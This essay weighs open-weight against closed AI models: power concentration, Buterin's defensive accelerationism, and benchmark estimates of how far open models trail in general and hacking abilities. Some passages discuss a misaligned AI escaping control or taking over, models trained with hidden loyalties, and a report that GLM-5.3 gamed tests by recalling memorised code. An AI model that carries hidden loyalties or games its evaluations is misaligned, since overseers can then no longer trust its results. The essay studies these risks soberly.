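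Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, and he accepted that it might make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He did not conclude that secrecy was better. He was writing mainly about source code and research ideas, before companies began publishing the weights of powerful language models. Weights give a rival a working system but not the methods for building a better one, so publishing them may narrow the gap between competitors less than he feared. When a company also publishes its methods, his argument applies in full.

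Neither remedy works equally well against every danger:

| Danger | Publish the models | Supervise a few developers |
|---|---|---|
| A few suppliers set prices and terms | Customers can switch or run a model themselves | Regulators can police prices, but customers still have few suppliers |
| A small group seizes a state | Others have AI to resist with, unless the group's is much better | Auditors may uncover the plan, unless they are part of it |
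| Governments and firms stop needing people | People can own AI that earns for them, but firms can also replace workers more cheaply | Governments can tax and redistribute, if they still answer to voters |

### Why each remedy alarms the other side

Drago and Laine regard locking down the laboratories as the most likely way to trigger the intelligence curse. They criticise the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a government-led project. They also criticise PauseAI's proposal for a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model above a billion parameters, a limit that the largest of Ai2's tiny Olmicro models would exceed. Drago and Laine compare the promise that such authorities would use their power kindly, or give it up later, to the Leninist theory that a workers' state would eventually wither away, when in fact it grew stronger under Stalin. They argue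 that even a well-meaning government would need its citizens less if it earned its money from AI, so the citizens would find it harder to make it give up power.

Safety advocates fear that spreading powerful models would give terrorists the same tools as everyone else, and that a disaster would then concentrate power anyway. Drago and Laine partly agree. They expect that governments would quickly centralise control, and keep the new powers afterwards, if someone used AI for a major terrorist attack or an AI system caused mass deaths by itself. They urge supporters of liberty to be the strongest advocates of technology that prevents such disasters, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software. This is close to Buterin's defensive accelerationism, which they cite. Their concession to safety advocates makes the case for openness depend on safety work that has mostly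 not been done.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right that competition makes firms replace people, free models could speed up that replacement. Publishing a model that can do a clerk's job makes it available to employers as well as clerks. Drago and Laine want developers to favour tools that help workers over systems that replace them, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control which way people use it.

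The camps also disagree about whether spreading AI would help against a system that had escaped human control. Drago and Laine think it would be harder for such a system to take over if the rest of the world also had capable AI. They make an exception for a system that could improve itself extremely fast, because then the only protection would be never building it. Most of the safety advocates who want very few developers have that kind of system in mind.

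### What open models do and do not redistribute

A free model can be expensive to run. Holding GLM-5.3's 1.5 terabytes of weights in memory takes at least 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. At about $31,000 each, the 2025 price implied by MIRI's treaty proposal, the chips would cost almost $600,000. Users can compress the weights to fit fewer chips, usually with some loss of quality. Drago and Laine hope every home will eventually have a powerful chip, but admit that large providers run models cheaply by pooling requests from many users, which a household cannot do. Bostrom noted in 2017 that free software equalises welfare only among people with the hardware and skill to use it.

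Most people will therefore rent computing power, often from the same large companies that sell access to closed models. They would be less dependent than customers of a closed model, since they could move the weights to another host if the first one raised its prices. But they would still depend on whoever owned the chips.

The concentration of computing power matters more when the outcome depends on how many copies of a model each side can run. Suppose each copy of an open model needs 20 chips. A government with a million chips can run 50,000 copies, and a citizens' group with 100 chips can run five. Publishing the model does not change that ratio. Five copies are plenty for checking a medical diagnosis or searching leaked documents, but they are of little use against a government that has 50,000 copies reading everybody's messages. Openness therefore protects people much better against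 dependence on a supplier than against a coup.

Open models also trail the best closed ones, by about three months on Raschka's estimate. Businesses can usually accept that lag, but whether a society can depends on how much an advantage in intelligence is worth, which Drago and Laine consider unsettled. In finance, or in a race to make a discovery, a slightly better system may win the entire reward. In other work, extra intelligence may add little because people lack some fact or have to wait for a physical process. For a group planning a coup, a three-month lead might be enough if it let the group do something that others couldn't reverse. The lead might also be longer than outsiders could measure, because the group could use models that its company had never released.

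Dependence on one country is also a problem, since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Released weights cannot be recalled, which worries safety advocates but protects users in this case. If Beijing ordered its companies to stop publishing models, a Kenyan hospital could keep using those it had already downloaded. But it would have no right to newer ones, and its models would gradually become outdated. Supply can also be interrupted without a political decision, as when Meta kept its flagship model closed for several months in 2026 after years of open releases. Users also cannot easily tell from the weights whether a developer trained in a political slant or a hidden loyalty, so a secretly loyal model could spread by free download as well as through a company's service.

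None of this affects the governments Amodei fears most, since a state can keep its most dangerous model secret. That weakens both the case for banning open models and the case that publishing them protects people living under such a state.

### Evidence on prices and market shares

The best evidence for openness concerns prices. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, which found that open models cost 70 to 90% less to use than equally intelligent closed ones. Demirer and colleagues also found that the market shares of open and closed models in one online marketplace moved with their relative prices and abilities. Customers there evidently treat the two as substitutes, as competition requires. The finding covers only that marketplace, and it does not show how much more closed developers would charge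 if open models disappeared.

Mozilla's estimate of open models' shares of work and revenue implies that they earn about a twelfth as much per unit of work as closed ones. The comparison is rough, because customers may give closed models the harder and more valuable tasks. Open models save customers a lot of money, but almost all the revenue, and therefore most of the money for the next generation of models, still goes to closed developers. As Bostrom noted, economists have long argued that some monopoly profit encourages innovation. Openness could therefore slow progress if it took much of that profit away, but so far it has not come close to doing so.

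Björkegren looked for broader effects in the bond market. He compared 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, measuring interest rates on long-term American government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Investors may have expected open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or expected more companies to borrow for their own computing equipment.

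The result provides little evidence about power. Under the theory Björkegren tests, rates rise if people expect either great abundance or the end of the world, because both make saving less worthwhile. Higher rates after an open release could therefore support either camp's view. In some of his tests, the rise was hard to distinguish from the existing trend, although the difference between open and closed releases was more robust. Björkegren cautions that he has few data points and that release dates might coincide with other market movements.

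### Who checks the overseers

The remedy many safety advocates prefer depends on overseers who are competent, independent and hard to capture. Drago and Laine quote PauseAI's admission that centralising AI might make takeovers easier by creating "a single point of failure". One response is to prevent any overseer from acting alone, as MIRI's draft treaty does by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve certain training runs. Neither government could then secretly favour its own developers in those runs. But the two governments together would be deciding for everyone else, including companies in Nairobi or São Paulo.

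The safety tests Amodei proposes also don't address abuses of power, because they cover hacking, biological and alignment risks. He accepts that testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese government to take part, which he thinks is possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. A model could pass all of these tests and still be excellent for watching dissidents. Amodei relies on chip controls to deal with that danger abroad, but they would not stop an American government from misusing American models.

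Ordinary democratic checks would have to cover that case, but Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues, expect AI to weaken them. Courts, legislatures and a free press have some power of their own, but they also rely on citizens who can strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders. Independent oversight would be much easier to set up while governments and companies still need people's work. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to care about how soon workers lose their jobs, which many of them treat as a separate issue.

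### Measures that both camps could accept

Rules on how companies and governments use their own best models would address the danger of a coup directly. A law could prevent any one person from directing such a system alone, require records that people outside the chain of command can read, and have auditors check the system for hidden loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose similar measures, and also want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that no group has them to itself. Openness advocates could accept these rules because they put no limit on publishing weights. Safety advocates would gain a way to notice an AI system misbehaving inside a company. The companies might object that outsiders would see their trade secrets.

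In 2017, Bostrom similarly recommended partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good for both present and future generations, while openness about code and science was harder to judge. A company could involve outsiders in this way without publishing any weights, and publishing them would not be enough to do so.

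Public computing power answers the strongest objection to open weights as a remedy for concentrated power. Microsoft's letter calls for governments to give startups and researchers more of it, and outside safety researchers need it too. At the prices above, the chips to run 100 full-size copies of GLM-5.3 would cost about $60 million, not counting buildings and electricity. Training one leading model costs more than that. The camps would probably agree on a public facility that let universities, newspapers and hospitals run and test existing models, but they would disagree about one that trained a new frontier model and published the weights.

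Such a facility would also need protection from the government that paid for it. If a minister could cut off a newspaper's access, the newspaper would be no safer than with a private supplier. An independent board could allocate the computing time under published rules, as research councils in many countries do with grants. Users could also keep copies of their models in case they had to move elsewhere.

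## Defensive accelerationism as a proposed synthesis

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the openness advocates' fear of concentrated power and the safety advocates' fear of superintelligent AI. He proposes defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. He introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and revised it in *d/acc* (2025), partly in response to safety advocates. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

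Buterin wrote the first essay a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. He agrees with Andreessen that delay is harmful, and cites the large rise in life expectancy over the past century. But he thinks direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right direction. He also polled people on three platforms about a technology too dangerous for everyone to use, asking whether they would rather one party had a monopoly on it or everyone waited ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose to wait, whichever monopolist he named. They are not typical of the public, but their preference for delay is notable because many of them probably like new technology.

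### Which technologies he would speed up

Buterin asks whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers, and whether it spreads control or concentrates it. An air filter does well on both counts, because it harms nobody and its owner controls it. Compulsory tracking tags might prevent some attacks, but they would give great power to whoever watched the recordings. An open model that is good at hacking spreads control but may help attackers.

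Vitalik Buterin thinks people's ability to govern themselves depends partly on how easily they can defend themselves. Where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, small communities can govern themselves. Where it is hard, people tend to fight until the strongest rules, or accept a protector who never gives up power. He therefore criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence, because they might prevent the dictatorship they fear most and still leave everyone exposed to a catastrophe.

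He would speed up work in four main fields:

- *Physical defence* includes solar panels and batteries, which make a community less dependent on distant suppliers.
- *Biosecurity* includes monitoring wastewater for new viruses, filtering indoor air, and publishing instructions for making vaccines.
- *Cyber defence* includes hardware that outsiders can verify, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification.
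- *Information defence* means tools for public reasoning, such as prediction markets and Community Notes, the system on the social network X through which users add context to misleading posts.

### What he accepts from safety advocates

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that protective technologies may arrive too late if superintelligence is only about six years away, and that governments must therefore also slow dangerous ones. He conceded that his first essay had offered no specific way to do this, and suggested two in *d/acc*.

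The first is legal liability. Buterin would start with users, who decide what an AI does and, if liable, would have a reason to prefer tools they control over agents that act alone. Many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. He accepted that this works less well for open models, but expected the most powerful models to be closed. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it and causes a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

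This incentive weakens as the harm grows beyond what a company can pay. Suppose, hypothetically, that a water company faces a 1% chance each year that an AI system will hijack its computers and do $50 million of damage. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, so halving the risk would save it $250,000 a year and justify spending $200,000. But if the company has only $10 million to lose, its expected loss is $100,000, and halving the risk saves only $50,000. It then has no financial reason to spend the $200,000. Compulsory insurance could help, although no insurer could cover the worst disasters.

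Buterin would turn to his second measure only if he were convinced that liability was too weak. It would allow the world to cut its available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. In one version, manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each signature would apply to every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's data centres while leaving another's running.

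Buterin still preferred a hardware pause in 2026, when he responded to Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a pause on AI data centres by saying that an ability to reduce computing power by 90 to 99% would be better, according to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* (Basu, 2026). He feared that limits on large facilities could hurt smaller, decentralised ones. But he regards both liability and the hardware pause as stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

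### What he keeps from openness advocates

Buterin rejects any plan that relies on the right people getting the most powerful AI first. He thinks it is risky for the United States to win the race and then impose limits on China, as Aschenbrenner proposes, and would rather limit everyone equally. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that protect people without taking away their freedom.

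Buterin's newest argument is about safety advocates' own strategies. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, published on 1 December 2026, describes his objections to "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories gain a lead, push for a worldwide halt and share the benefits later. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander uses the label more broadly, for every approach that does not aim at a global pause. Buterin points out that the plan works only if someone can align a powerful system and stay in control of it during a race. If several laboratories adopted the plan, each might see the others' progress as a threat, and all would have reasons to be secretive.

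Buterin is sympathetic to companies that publish weights, because countries could otherwise depend on a few firms. But he also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all. These two ideas cannot apply to the same model, because dividing the weights protects nobody if anyone can download the full set. Buterin would therefore have to say which models belong in the sandbox and which are safe to publish.

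### Who gains more from access in cyber security

Defensive accelerationism does not by itself require open weights, since a government could subsidise air filters and secure software while every frontier model stayed closed. Whether wide access to a model helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on what each side lacked before.

In cyber security, attackers and defenders both lack people who can find flaws in software, and a capable model can do some of that work for either. Defenders have some advantages, since they can search their own code before they release it and one fix can protect millions of users. An unchanged program also has a limited number of flaws, so repeated searches should eventually find fewer. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls wide access the best way to give defenders tools to secure their own sites. Hugging Face, for example, used open models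 against the July attack.

These advantages take time to matter. A fix protects only people who install it, and a hospital may depend on old equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates. Companies also keep adding new code, with new flaws. An attacker can use a new model on the day of release, while a defender may need weeks to find a flaw, fix it and update every machine. Attackers could therefore have the advantage just after a release, and defenders some months later. This delay is a good reason to give defenders a head start, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, but a weak reason to keep a model closed forever.

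Some flaws take much longer to fix than others. *AI #197*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cyber security around the start of December 2026. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Anthropic, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Replacing encryption means changing every system that uses it, and an attacker who recorded old messages could still decrypt them later. Mowshowitz warns that unexpected AI abilities could be terrifying if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead. Openness advocates could reply that the systems needing new encryption are all over the world, and many of their owners will need good tools to replace the old encryption.

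### Why biology may be different

Defenders against a pandemic mostly lack physical things, such as vaccine factories, clinical trials and clean air in buildings. A model can help design a vaccine, but people still have to give it to a billion others. Would-be attackers often lack knowledge and practical skill, and a model could supply some of both. They also need materials and laboratory work, so instructions alone are not enough. But after one successful attack, a virus spreads by itself, and human bodies cannot be patched like software. Publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities could therefore help attackers sooner than defenders, which is why Amodei chose biology for his reply to Microsoft's letter.

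Buterin proposes having defences in place that work against many viruses. In *d/acc* he imagines a pandemic in 2042. A software update lets people's pocket air testers detect the new virus, air filtering is already widespread, and 60% of people wear a mask when a tester finds the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months.

An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new virus would spread from each person to three others, and filtered air halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice and this cuts their transmission by 60%, the average falls by another 36%, to 0.96. The outbreak would then die out, even though the filters were imperfect and 40% of people ignored the advice.

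However, the filters and testers have to be installed before the virus arrives, and many buildings have neither. Filters would also do little against a disease that spreads through water or touch. Publishing a model does not get this equipment installed, so someone could support all of Buterin's biological programme and still want to withhold a model that helps people make viruses until the equipment is in place.

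### Whether dispersed defence can stop a misaligned system

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues that people have usually fixed the problems that earlier technology caused, such as smog. Safety advocates object that people must survive the first failure in order to fix it. A system that escaped human control might need to succeed only once, and could attack whichever defence was weakest.

Buterin lists three main ways AI could take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people. He proposes a field of defence against each. In July 2025 he applied this reasoning to *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which has a misaligned AI killing humanity by 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay in *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027* to comment on it. Buterin accepted the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument, but objected that the leading AI becomes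 enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if AI could cure most diseases by then, it could also help people detect and stop a new one.

The reply assumes that defenders would have good AI and could trust it. If most of them ran copies of the same open model, a flaw in its training would affect all of them at once. Naam proposes using different developers' systems to check each other, which would help if the systems had different flaws. He also says he would change his mind if he believed that one model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Many safety advocates already believe this about future models, so they could accept everything he says about today's models and still disagree with him.

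In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Buterin explained why even a small lead in AI might become decisive. Suppose one developer's AI has an ability of 10 units and another's has 9. If both double every year, the leader will always be 11% ahead. But if better AI speeds up AI research, growth might get faster as ability rises. If each developer's ability is multiplied every year by a fifth of its current level, the leader goes from 10 to 20, then 80, then 1,280, while its rival goes from 9 to about 16, then 52, then 551. After three years the leader is more than twice as capable. Defensive tools spread among many people would protect them much better in the first case than in the second.

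Some safety advocates have moved closer to Buterin's position. Six writers, including Kokotajlo and others who worked on *AI 2027*, published a plan in July 2026 that would slow the research leading to superintelligence, require more transparency from laboratories, and spread power across more companies and countries. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that delay would give society more time to prepare. He would rely on delay much more than Buterin does, but both want to use the extra time to prepare and to prevent a single winner.

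### Whether a hardware pause brings back central control

Openness advocates have good reason to distrust a switch that can stop most of the world's AI hardware. Buterin replies that his version exempts consumer devices and, unlike an export control, cannot single out one user, company or country. The weekly signatures would also be so inconvenient for ordinary users that governments would struggle to extend the scheme to them.

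These protections would help, but they have limits. Any of the three bodies could stop all the hardware by refusing to sign, so each would have enormous bargaining power. Exempting home computers would do little for people who use large open models. Running GLM-5.3 at full size takes at least 19 industrial chips, so most of its users would lose access along with the customers of closed laboratories. Defenders would also lose the computing power they were using to find security flaws.

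Cheating would be most advantageous during a pause. If a government had secretly removed the lock from 2% of the world's computing power, and the pause left only 1% for everyone else, its share of usable computing power would rise from 2% to two-thirds. The random inspections Buterin proposes would have to be very effective to prevent that. Hardware built before the scheme began would have no lock, so the pause would not be of much use until owners had replaced it.

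### Who has adopted the idea

Founders and researchers are the most visible adopters so far. Entrepreneur First, a London company that helps people start businesses, ran a programme called def/acc for founders working on defensive technology. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) was part of a one-day summit at Ethereum's main conference, where Buterin spoke alongside the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. Buterin was pleased that people working on biology, software and neurotechnology took an interest in each other's projects, though this interest doesn't show that d/acc has made anyone safer.

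In *d/acc*, Buterin also listed progress on open-source vaccines, Community Notes and prediction markets. The last two began before he named d/acc, so they are better evidence that such tools can work than that his idea produced them. He admitted that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary. Some companies supported by Balvi, his fund for work on Covid and other airborne diseases, had built successful open-source businesses, but others in these fields would need continuing support.

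Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, sees the general problem as how a civilisation can supply enough safety as its technology becomes more powerful. Markets supply too little safety because people who provide it often cannot charge everyone they protect, such as all those who enter a shared building with filtered air. Buterin has worked on ways to pay for such public goods without letting a government or a few rich donors choose them. One is quadratic funding, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred donations of $1 produce a total of $10,000, while one donation of $100 produces only $100. A matching pool pays the difference between the donations and the total, or less if the pool is too small.

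This favours well-known projects, which is a problem for defensive technologies such as wastewater sensors, because few people will campaign for them. In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a particular result instead of judging how valuable each is to humanity. AI models extend those comparisons to the many pairs that no juror has seen, and the scheme favours the models that agree best with the jurors. Both schemes divide money that donors have already provided, so neither ensures that there will be enough.

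## Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

Defensive accelerationism and Toner's adaptation buffer both depend on how long defenders have before a dangerous model is free to download. The relevant measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from two to eight months, and the lowest and highest are for the same model.

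### Months and points

The simplest method uses a single score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) takes an open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two scores. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

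But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. The gap in months measures how long ago closed models were at the open model's level, and the gap in points measures how much they have improved since. The gap in points can grow while the gap in months stays the same. A four-month lag means a gap of four points if closed models gain one point a month, but eight points if they gain two.

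### A general index

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported both a time gap and a score gap, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch identified the highest-scoring open model and the most recent date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The average score gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

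The measured lag depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, about two points below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up under the stricter rule, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either score, which spans more than ten points.

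Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise public scores, and because closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, supports the first reason with a comparison in which public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Private benchmarks can also overstate the gap, since the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting may lower the scores.

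### Public and private tests

DeepSeek's own results put its open model V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead estimated a lag of about eight months, based on five fields and including some non-public tests.

CAISI jointly estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. It reported scores of 800 for V4 Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

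CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 93%. GPQA can't reveal much of a lag because all good models score near the maximum. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the two scored 42% and 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model released six months earlier, though the gap in hacking was about four months.

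Private tests are harder to train for, but outsiders cannot check them, so anyone who relies on the longer estimate has to trust CAISI. CAISI sells no models, but it is part of a government that is competing with China over AI.

### Hacking tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises a data analyst might solve to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also ran it ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

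AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities slightly. AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these results. The results also can't be used to predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

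Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI's parent agency called it the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking tasks and estimated that it trails closed models by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in September. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough that it could be chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so this result implies a lag of a little over four months.

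All 410 attempts, probably ten per flaw, were on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On an internal Anthropic test of 100 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time. Researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. That trial is closer to real hacking than a benchmark, but experts were directing the work.

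Anthropic sells closed models and wants tests for capable open ones, so it has an interest in GLM-5.3 looking dangerous. It also has a reason not to advertise that a free model nearly matches one it restricts. Z.ai has a simpler interest in high benchmark scores, which directly affect its share price, as Lambert points out in his August post *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind at turning them into attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). Baptista and Chen of Reuters noted that nobody had independently verified these figures. Because both companies had something to gain from a high score, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between rivals usually is, and the government estimate is more useful.

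GLM-5.3 looks weaker in the newest measurements. On 16 October Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind on an index of hacking benchmarks, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch's research. Later that month the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

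| Tester | Open model | Field | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a simulated network |
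| CAISI's parent agency, reported in October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by about as much as Epoch's results under its strict and generous rules on the general index, so the difference may come mostly from method. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December is shorter than any estimate in the table, but it is for a different model. Overall, open models seem to trail by roughly three to eight months, and the trend depends on the field. AISI found the lag in hacking shrinking, while Epoch found the general lag growing slightly.

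### Why a lag in scores may not be a lag in danger

CAISI and AISI tested closed models with some of their developers' protections switched off, to measure the most the models could do. A criminal who pays for the same models faces those protections. But GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten attack-building tasks, and outsiders found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass. An open model that trails by four months in the tests may therefore already be the best hacking tool a criminal can get. In that case, the relevant lag is the time since any model first had a comparable ability, because defenders have had that long to prepare.

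An average score can also hide whether a model has reached a dangerous capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a July test of Moonshot's model on the same 41 Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which built complete attacks in Anthropic's tests. The set-ups differed, but a reassuring result for one open model evidently goes out of date quickly.

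Some success on these tests comes from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Sometimes the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it may inflate the scores of both open and closed models without changing the lag much. It matters more for judging the danger, since a model can't remember a hospital's private software. The simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, which the institutes took to mean that it could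 attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access.

A trailing model can also be more dangerous than its score suggests. Attackers do not need the newest flaw if their victims are slow to update. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Trailing models can cost less to run, too. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although that would not help with a step V4 Pro can never manage.

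### What a short lag means for each camp

A lag of a few months weakens some openness advocates' argument that open models add little risk because they are much weaker than closed ones. That argument was easier to defend in 2025, when AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking. Restraint by a single open developer may also bring limited benefits, because another open developer may catch up much sooner than the lag behind closed models suggests. GLM-5.3 passed Kimi K3 on many benchmarks less than a month after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. For restraint to achieve more, most of the capable open developers would have to hold back together.

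Even a few weeks can be valuable to defenders. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). By late May, about seven weeks later, those organisations had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years (SecureWorld, *Alert*). In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If he is right, four months would be enough time for a browser maker but far too little for a hospital.

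Each camp has some arguments that depend on a short lag and others that depend on a long one. Openness advocates need a short lag for open models to prevent a monopoly, but a long one for those models to be harmless. Safety advocates cite a short lag as a reason for urgency, but those who rely on closed labs to encounter dangers first need a long one. Both camps are therefore less likely to settle on a figure simply because it suits them.

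All of these estimates also measure the lag from the date a company announces or releases a model. Lambert thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better internal models than Z.ai or Moonshot, and that they take months to release them, while Z.ai probably takes days. If he is right, the real lag between the labs is longer than the measured one. That would give the leading labs more time to deal with a problem, but it wouldn't help a hospital, which can't prepare for an ability it hasn't heard of.

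Nobody in this group measured the lag in biology, the field that worries Amodei most. CAISI checked how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, and found that it answered more of them than American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The hacking figures therefore cannot show how long an open model would take to match a closed one that could help make a virus.

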